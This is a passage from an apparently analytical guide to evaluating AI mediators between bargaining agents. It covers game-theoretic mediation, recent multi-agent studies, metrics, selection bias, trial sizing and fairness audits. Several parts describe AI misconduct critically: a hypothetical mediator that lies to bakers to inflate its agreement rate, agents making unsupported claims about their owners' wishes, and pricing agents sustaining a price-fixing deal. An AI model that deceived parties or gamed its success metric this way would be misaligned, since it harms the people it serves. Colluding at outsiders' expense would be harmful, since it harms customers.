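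Keeping all the agents with the mediator was harder when there were three. In one game, each agent could contribute one unit to a common pot, which was doubled and shared equally. If all three contributed, each gained 1 unit. If only two contributed, they gained 1/3 each and the free-rider gained 4/3. A mediator that maximised its members' total gain contributed for them even when only two had joined, so the third agent did better by staying out.

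The solution was to make the mediator contribute less often for small groups. If it contributes for two members only 75 percent of the time, the free-rider's expected gain falls from 4/3 to 1, the same as it would get by joining. Ivanov and colleagues built this into the training, and it made a bigger difference in larger groups. With ten agents, the simple mediator achieved less than 1 percent of the possible gain, while the one trained to discourage free-riding achieved 83 percent.

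### Letting language models choose the mediator

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was apparently the first study to give language models a mediator of this kind. Six models played four games in which each player gains by not cooperating, and each model was told to maximise its own points. Before each mediated game, every player proposed a rule for the mediator. The players voted on the proposals, then each decided separately whether to delegate its move to a mediator using the winning rule. Other versions used repeated play, reputations, or contracts under which players paid each other for particular moves.

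In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Added to the game | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners with visible histories | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not calculated |
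| A mediator to delegate to | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The margins of error for mediation and contracts overlap, so the experiment doesn't clearly favour either. Mediation did less well mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and a small version of Qwen, didn't delegate consistently. Some proposed rules were also faulty. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, delegating would have been an equilibrium under 80 to 89 percent of the proposals, and the rate was lower in the other two games.

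The experiment shows that language models can design a commitment device and work out why using it is in their interest. It shows much less about ordinary mediation. The players knew all the payoffs, so the mediator had no private information to draw out or trades to discover.

Contracts between agents also need a third party to record what they agreed and enforce it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a board game in which two players cross a grid of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player can promise to give up chips for the other's later moves and then break the promise, much as the café owner could take the oven and withhold the second payment.

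In one version, the players negotiate a contract before they move, and a separate language model, the judge, turns it into code that transfers the chips automatically. A player who can't deliver a promised chip scores zero. In another version, the contract stays in ordinary language, and the judge reads the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the contract covers the move. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce better joint outcomes than trading alone. Because the judge's decisions bind the players, this result supports automated arbitration after a deal more than mediation before one.

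### What the agents should show each other

Agents that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate without a mediator. Suppose each company submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies get 3 points each, and a company that submits anything else against this program gets at most 1. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes a version by Tennenholtz in which a third party reveals each program's code to the others before they act. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for similar games, and the models produced both cooperative and deceptive programs.

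This would be hard to apply to language models. Someone can read a ten-line program and see what it will do, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret that way. Its instructions and logs are readable, but they may contain the owner's reservation value. If the café owner's agent shared its instructions to prove its good faith, the baker's agent would learn that the café could pay $9,000.

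Erdogan and colleagues had ten language models trade, bargain and take part in auctions, usually against copies of themselves, and varied how much each agent knew about the others' values. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95 percent of the possible gains when they knew only how the others' values and costs ranked. When they knew the exact figures, they demanded more and many trades failed, which reduced the gains to 64 percent.

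The effect of sharing exact figures depended on the model. In a trading game with two goods, sharing them lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 percent. A mediator therefore shouldn't assume that disclosure helps. It can collect exact figures in caucus and use them to draft a proposal, as Erdogan and colleagues suggest, without passing them on. If the agents will keep bargaining, it could test how the models respond and then tell each agent which goods the other side values most, without giving the amounts.

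### One agent for everyone or one agent each

If separate agents have so much trouble cooperating, their users might do better to share one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements in 77 scenarios, using up to five models. In the team arrangement, each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. In the other, a single coordinator received every user's request. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

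| What the users shared | Measure | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A deadline for a software release | Value of released work, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A full clinic calendar, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

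In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

These results show that separate agents can waste a shared resource even when each is competent. They don't show whether mediation works, because the teams had no mediator, and the coordinator replaced the users' agents and made the decisions itself. No user could turn down its plan.

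The study also scored the group's combined results, which can improve even when one user loses. Suppose two researchers share a nightly computing budget. If they split it, the first finishes work worth 5 and the second finishes work worth 3. If a coordinator gives the whole budget to the first researcher, that researcher finishes work worth 10. The total rises from 8 to 10, but the second researcher gets nothing. A mediator would need the second researcher's consent, perhaps in return for first claim on the next night's budget.

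In a further test that came closer to mediation, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, an agent with no work of its own, to the teams sharing a computing budget. In some versions, only the lead could start or stop jobs, which made it more like an arbitrator. In others, it could only advise, like a mediator who proposes terms. Teams with a lead did better than teams without one in every version. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, it did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of sixteen. This supports formulation between agents, although the lead's goal was the total value and not a deal that each user would accept.

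Other settings didn't need a third party. In the clinic, better instructions to the agents raised Opus 5's success rate across all scenarios from 71 to 95 percent, higher than the 84 percent reached with a coordinator. An operator should therefore try clearer procedures before adding a mediator to settle an apparent conflict.

### Which findings about human mediators carry over

The problem of private information is almost the same for software agents. An agent that bargains for the café owner has the same reason to hide the $9,000 limit as the owner does, and the auction results suggest what can happen if the agent reveals it. To get honest reports, a mediator still needs a rule that rewards honesty.

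Broken promises may be a bigger problem between software agents than between people. Wyse and colleagues point out that anyone can start and shut down an agent at will, so it may have no lasting reputation to protect. *CoopEval* gives this concern some support. When partners changed every round, the models cooperated much less than with a steady partner, even though they could see each other's past behaviour. Deposits, escrow and contracts that bind the agent's owner therefore matter more than the agent's assurances.

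Anger and face-saving are less likely to matter. When Tewolde and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons players gave for their moves, it found self-interest everywhere and almost no competitiveness or dislike of unequal outcomes. But the players had been told to maximise their points, and the reasons a model gives may not be what drove its choice. A model can also write angry messages if its role calls for them, as the jersey buyer did. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), language models play disputants who express emotion and then rate their own satisfaction. Such simulations imitate human disputants, so they can't show whether an agent bargaining for someone needs calming.

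An agent may immediately accept a fair offer, but its owner may still feel hurt and reject the deal because the other side never apologised. If the owners have to approve the result, a mediator needs to find out what they would be ashamed or angry to sign, and the agents may not know.

Facilitation may still be useful because agents often act before reading their messages. In the group orders studied by Paliskara and colleagues, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of cases, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 percent. A human facilitator gets angry people to listen to each other, but with fast agents, a simple check by the platform can achieve much of this.

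### When the mediator and a party share a model

Few companies make the leading language models, so a mediator will often run on the same model as a party's agent. The two may therefore make the same mistakes, though sharing a model doesn't by itself make the mediator side with that party.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that copies of an agent can behave alike. Nine agents chose between two services, and the group could complete eight jobs if at least six chose the first service and at least two chose the second. Agents that received the same information tended to make the same choice, which left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced this waste, but giving all nine the same number did not.

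A mediator could assign the agents to services and avoid the problem. But if the agents disagreed about the facts of a dispute, a mediator that shared a model with one of them might find that agent's misreading plausible and treat their agreement as confirmation. The party with the matching model could also prepare better by rehearsing its case on a copy of the mediator thousands of times and keeping the wording that won the best proposal. Both risks are inferences that the experiments above can't settle. Wyse and colleagues, for example, always paired a model with its own copy, so any bias their judge had towards agents running on a particular model would have favoured both players equally.

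An operator could test whether sharing a model with the mediator gives a party an advantage by running the same invented dispute several times, with a mediator whose model matches the first party's agent, the second's, or neither. If the price moves towards whichever party has the matching model, the operator should use a third model. Telling both parties which model the mediator runs on would at least let the other side rehearse with it too.

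### Deals at outsiders' expense

The rule that gets two agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma can also help them exploit someone else. Suppose two shops let agents set their prices. If both keep prices high, each earns $3,000 a month. If both cut prices, each earns $1,000. If only one cuts, it earns $5,000 and the other earns nothing. These are the data swap's payoffs in thousands of dollars, so the same mediator would keep both prices high, and the shops' customers would pay more.

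The deal is a Pareto improvement for the two shops, so neither would complain. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this use of their results, because cooperation among agents that disregard everyone else can reduce society's overall welfare. A mediator that judges a deal only by what the parties gain can't tell an efficient trade from a price-fixing agreement. Its operator has to decide in advance which subjects it will refuse to mediate, starting with prices between competitors, and keep records that a regulator can read. This is more urgent with software because two pricing agents could renew such an agreement every few minutes without either owner having asked for it.

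### Agents that misstate their users' wishes

An agent may mislead a mediator by bluffing for its owner. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) distinguishes mediators that can verify what agents report about themselves from those that can't. Verification can deal with bluffing, and so can a rule that rewards honesty.

An agent may also get its owner's wishes wrong. In the group orders and bookings, a language model checked what Claude agents had told each other about people and found at least one unsupported claim in more than half of the team runs. In 65 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model, an agent made a change that went against the special request. Nobody compared the checking model's judgements with human ones, so the rate of unsupported claims is uncertain.

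A rule that rewards honesty can't prevent these errors, because the agent gains nothing from them. Suppose the café owner needs the oven this week, but the owner's agent mistakenly tells the mediator that any date will do. The mediator proposes delivery in a month at $7,500, and both agents accept. The operator records a success, although the café opens without an oven.

The mediator could catch this by asking the owner. Before the talks, each owner would confirm a short statement of their limits, their priorities and what the agent may sign without asking. The mediator would treat anything else the agent said about its owner as unconfirmed, and send the owner any term that went beyond the statement. Asking about every term would lose the speed that made agents attractive, so an owner might let the agent settle a $20 refund alone but insist on approving the purchase of an oven.

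## Judging whether the mediation worked

The café that opened without its oven still counts as a success if the operator records only whether the agents reached a deal. Other measures would detect that failure but miss other kinds of failure.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | How many disputes end in a deal | Deals that one party should have refused |
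| Efficiency | Whether a deal better for both was available | Who got most of the gain |
| Distribution | How the parties split the gain | Gains that neither of them found |
| Satisfaction | How the parties feel about the deal and the process | Harm they haven't noticed |
| Compliance | Whether they did what they promised | Promises too vague to break |
| Recurrence | Whether the dispute came back | People who gave up instead of complaining |

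### How a higher agreement rate can hide losses

Suppose two AI mediators each handle 100 negotiations in which a baker is selling an oven to a café. In 80 of them, some price suits both sides. In the other 20, a dealer will pay the baker $6,000 and the café would pay no more than $5,800, so the baker and the café shouldn't trade. Both mediators settle 70 of the first 80. The first mediator lets the other 20 talks end without a deal. The second falsely tells those 20 bakers that the dealer is likely to back out, and 15 of them sell to the café for $5,500.

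The second mediator's agreement rate is 85 percent, compared with 70 percent for the first. But in each of the 15 extra deals, the baker ends up $500 below their reservation value and the café gains only $300, so together they are $200 worse off than with no deal.

To detect a settlement that leaves a party worse off than its alternatives would, an operator has to record those alternatives before the mediator can influence what the party believes about them. The experiments described earlier mostly couldn't detect such a loss. Hale and Gratch scored every impasse as zero points, so any agreement was at least as good as walking away. In the apartment dispute that Salmon and colleagues used, the fallback was worth the same as the worst possible agreement.

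### Counting better and worse deals

Salmon and colleagues measured efficiency with a formula from Tripp and Sondak (1992), in *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*:

efficiency = 1,000 × [1 − better / (better + worse)]

"Better" is the number of possible agreements that would be a Pareto improvement on the signed agreement. "Worse" is the number of possible agreements that the signed agreement is a Pareto improvement on. The formula excludes agreements that would help one party and hurt the other.

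Suppose the baker and the café could sign any of five deals. As before, early delivery is worth $800 to the café and costs the baker $200. Waiting two months instead of one would cost the café $600.

| Deal | Baker's gain | Café's gain | Better deals | Worse deals | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two months, $7,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B: one month, $7,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | 1 | 1 | 500 |
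| C: this week, $8,000 | $1,800 | $1,800 | 0 | 2 | 1,000 |
| D: one month, $8,800 | $2,800 | $200 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E: this week, $9,500 | $3,300 | $300 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

Deal B scores 500 because C is better for both parties and A is worse for both. If A weren't on the list, B would score 0, so scores can be compared only between disputes with the same possible deals. A deal has no score if no other deal on the list is better for both parties or worse for both.

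Salmon and colleagues prefer this formula to adding up the parties' points, partly because a total can't show whether one party dominated the other. But the formula can't show that either, since deals C and E both score 1,000 even though the café gets half the gain in one and a twelfth in the other. An operator should therefore report each party's gain separately.

All of this requires knowing what the parties want, and what they say they want can change. When Hale and Gratch asked participants to divide their 100 points again after the dispute, the new rankings correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.58). A trial that pays participants according to fixed points avoids this problem, but those points may not reflect what people would care about in a real dispute.

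### Satisfaction and what happens later

Satisfaction is related to the quality of a deal but can't replace a measure of it. In Salmon and colleagues' study, the correlation between efficiency and satisfaction with the outcome was 0.60, so efficiency accounted for about a third of the variation in satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction separately from acceptance also helps. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, each simulated disputant says whether they accept the proposal, then privately reports how satisfied they are and whether they could express their real concerns.

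Operators can easily misread compliance if they look only at signed deals. Suppose one mediator settles 50 of 100 disputes and five of the deals collapse, while another settles 60 of 100 and nine collapse. The second has a higher failure rate, 15 percent against 10, but it leaves 51 disputes resolved instead of 45. It may have settled some harder cases. It is fairer to compare the mediators on every dispute they received, including those that ended in impasse.

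Follow-up matters most where a mediator has leverage, because agreements reached under pressure may not last.

### Why mediated disputes differ from the rest

Mediation can look harmful even when it helps, if a platform sends its worst disputes to the mediator. Suppose 70 percent of unmediated disputes settle, but only 50 percent of mediated ones do. If only 40 percent of the mediated disputes would have settled without mediation, then mediation raised their settlement rate by 10 percentage points.

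Gartner and Bercovitch, in *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, describe this problem in international conflicts. Mediators "get the tough cases", and settlements in those cases tend to be short-lived, even though mediation itself makes a settlement more likely to last.

Selection can also make mediators look more effective than they are, as the example of Camp David showed. In *The selection and signaling effects of third-party intervention*, Iwanami (2014) uses a formal model to argue that informed mediators tend to avoid disputes in which a party is resolute. Beardsley found that mediation tends to occur when the parties' problems are manageable, or when a party has a devious reason for accepting it, such as playing for time. So we can't correct a raw comparison of mediated and unmediated disputes just by assuming that the mediated ones were harder.

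A correlation between how often a mediator intervenes and how well the talks turn out can be misleading, even when the mediator is a computer. In Salmon and colleagues' experiment, pairs who received more proposals from the software reached less efficient agreements, but pairs who took longer also tended to receive more proposals. After the researchers adjusted for gender and the length of the talks, the link between proposals and efficiency was no longer statistically significant.

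The best remedy is random assignment. Since mediation is voluntary, an operator can randomise who is offered it, then compare everyone who got the offer, whether or not they accepted, with everyone who didn't. Suppose 40 percent accept, and 54 percent of disputes settle in the group offered mediation, against 50 percent in the group not offered it. If the offer makes no difference to people who decline it, mediation raised the settlement rate among those who accepted by 10 percentage points (the 4-point difference divided by 0.4).

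When researchers can't assign disputes at random, they can match similar ones, as Pechenkina did with ceasefires. But matching can't account for factors that nobody recorded, such as a grudge.

A selection model is also meant to account for unrecorded differences. It jointly estimates which disputes get a mediator and how disputes end, and allows hidden factors to affect both. Ideally, the model includes a factor that influences whether a mediator appears but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. In a court, this might be whether a mediator happened to be on duty that day.

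Correcting for selection can change the result. In Beardsley's analyses of international disputes, the type of mediator, the balance of power and the parties' previous dealings seemed to affect outcomes only after the models accounted for selection. In Crescenzi and colleagues' study, the effect of trade disappeared after the correction. Such corrections rest on assumptions that are hard to check, so a randomised trial is worth the effort when an operator can run one.

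### How many disputes a trial needs

Random assignment doesn't help much if the trial is too small. Suppose the true impasse rates are the ones Hale and Gratch observed, 54.2 percent without a mediator and 47.3 percent with the AI. A standard formula gives the number of disputes needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

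The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80 percent power. Putting in the two impasse rates gives

7.84 × (0.2482 + 0.2493) / 0.069² ≈ 820.

The comparison needs about 820 disputes in each group. Hale and Gratch had 55 and 59, which gave them only about an 11 percent chance of detecting the difference. To have an 80 percent chance, they would have needed the AI to cut the impasse rate from 54 percent to about 29 percent.

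A service where few disputes fail needs an even larger trial. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20 to 17.5 percent, about the same proportional improvement, takes roughly 3,800 disputes per group. A large platform could run a trial that size, but a university laboratory probably couldn't.

Smaller trials can still be useful if they measure the parties' payoffs, which carry more information than a yes-or-no outcome. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in payoffs takes about 175 disputes per group. If the trial relies on follow-up surveys and only 60 percent of people reply, an operator needs about 1,370 disputes to get answers about 820. Payment or court records would lose fewer cases.

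### What a benchmark with simulated parties can measure

Simulations are a cheap way to get large numbers. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, tested eight language models as mediators in 40 scenarios based on real conflicts, under 15 conditions each. A language model played every party. The researchers compared each mediated run with one that had no mediator, and a judging model scored the parties' agreement from 0 to 1. The mediator's result, called consensus gain, is

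100 × (score with mediator − score without) / (1 − score without).

If the parties reach 0.4 alone and 0.6 with a mediator, the gain is 0.2/0.6, or 33 percent of the remaining disagreement.

The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34.4 percent. Results varied by type of dispute, from an average of 41 percent in buying and selling to 17 percent in conflicts within organisations. This suggests experiments on refunds and sales make AI mediators look more capable than they would be in other kinds of dispute. Qwen3-30B was one of the two quickest models to step in when agreement fell but had the lowest gain, so an operator shouldn't treat quick intervention as a sign of success.

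The judging model's scores correlated well with those of human experts (0.82). However, the researchers may have biased the results by keeping only scenarios that ended in impasse three times in a row without a mediator. A scenario that settles 30 percent of the time would pass this filter about a third of the time by chance. If the same failed runs then serve as the comparison, even a mediator that said nothing would seem to help. Using new unmediated runs as the comparison would avoid this problem.

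Yun and colleagues measured only consensus, and by December 2026 better models were available than the eight they tested. The benchmark is more useful for finding weaknesses before a trial than for predicting how often real people will settle.

### Checking for unequal treatment

In the same benchmark, mediators did slightly but consistently worse as the parties' assigned cultures moved further from American norms. But the "Korean" and "Chinese" parties were language models with a summary of national values in their instructions, and all the messages were in English. It is still unknown whether real Korean or Chinese disputants would get worse mediation.

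The most useful audit for a builder comes from consumer complaint handling, a field close to mediation. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite 1,000 American consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that varied by age, education, social class and place. Three AI systems then chose a remedy for each version. Complaints that sounded older, more educated or higher in status got slightly more generous remedies, but no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point.

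Decisions on individual complaints were less stable. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time. Both results can be true. Suppose 100 people switch to a less educated style, and three lose a refund they would have received while two gain one. The average gap is one percentage point, but the style changed the result for five people.

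Some of the rewrites changed a fact by mistake. One checking model flagged 3.3 percent of them as changed in a way that could matter, and another flagged 11.7 percent, but decisions were nearly as unstable among the rewrites that neither flagged. Priest also tried putting every complaint into one plain style first. This cut one system's education gap by 94 percent, but it reversed the gap in another and didn't clearly make individual decisions more stable.

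These systems decided remedies, which is closer to arbitration than to mediation. A party can reject a mediator's proposal, but a low first proposal could still lower the final settlement, so the same test seems worth running on mediators.

A mediator's neutrality needs to be checked separately in each language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested the political neutrality of 11 models in 16 languages and found that the language of the prompt affected it about three times as much as the choice of model. The political lean in a given language also changed with the topic, so a developer can't remove it with one correction per language. A mediator that seems fair in Spanish when the dispute is about rent may not be fair when it is about custody.

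An auditor can also swap the parties. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps countries in a political conflict and has a judging model record which country each difference favours. A refusal to answer for only one country also counts as unequal treatment. In a tenancy dispute, the auditor could exchange the two parties' names and writing styles while leaving their claims unchanged.

Some differences in treatment are appropriate. A tenant who writes in short, simple sentences may need a simpler explanation, but shouldn't get a smaller proposed refund. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), which looked for responses to signs of social status in Chilean Spanish, describes separating status-driven treatment from sensible adaptation as an open problem. The safest way to test a mediator is probably to let its wording vary and check whether its proposed terms, warnings and requests for concessions stay the same.

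### A test plan for an AI mediator

Nobody seems to have run a trial with all of these parts.

1. Before the trial, run the mediator on several hundred recorded disputes. Change one party's language, cultural background or signs of status, and keep the facts fixed. Repeat some disputes unchanged to measure random variation, and change an important fact in others to confirm that the mediator responds to it.
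2. Record each party's priorities and alternatives before they meet the mediator. In a laboratory, pay participants by a fixed points table with a fallback that is better than some of the possible deals.
3. Randomly assign disputes to the AI mediator, a trained human mediator, no mediator, or a chatbot that gives both parties equal attention. This chatbot would spend as long with them as the AI mediator does, asking neutral questions and explaining the process without helping them settle. If it does as well as the mediator, the benefit may come from being heard or from having time to calm down.
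4. Give the human mediators the same information and text channel as the AI, and use many of them. *Power Echoes* (2026) found that human moderators who put protecting the weaker party first tended to support consumers, while those who valued order tended to support merchants. With only a few mediators, the trial could end up measuring their personal values.
5. Choose one main outcome in advance. Comparing the AI with three other groups gives three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent among them raises the requirement for the impasse comparison from 820 to about 1,100 disputes per group.
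6. Report each party's gain, and count how many signed below their reservation value. Break the results down by language and background. A trial sized for the overall effect will usually be too small to rule out differences between groups, which is why the first step matters.
7. After three to six months, check payments, complaints and court filings for every dispute, settled or not. Ask the parties whether the terms are working and whether they would sign again.

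The operator should also decide beforehand which results would stop a launch. A higher agreement rate shouldn't count in the mediator's favour if more people are signing deals worse than their alternatives.
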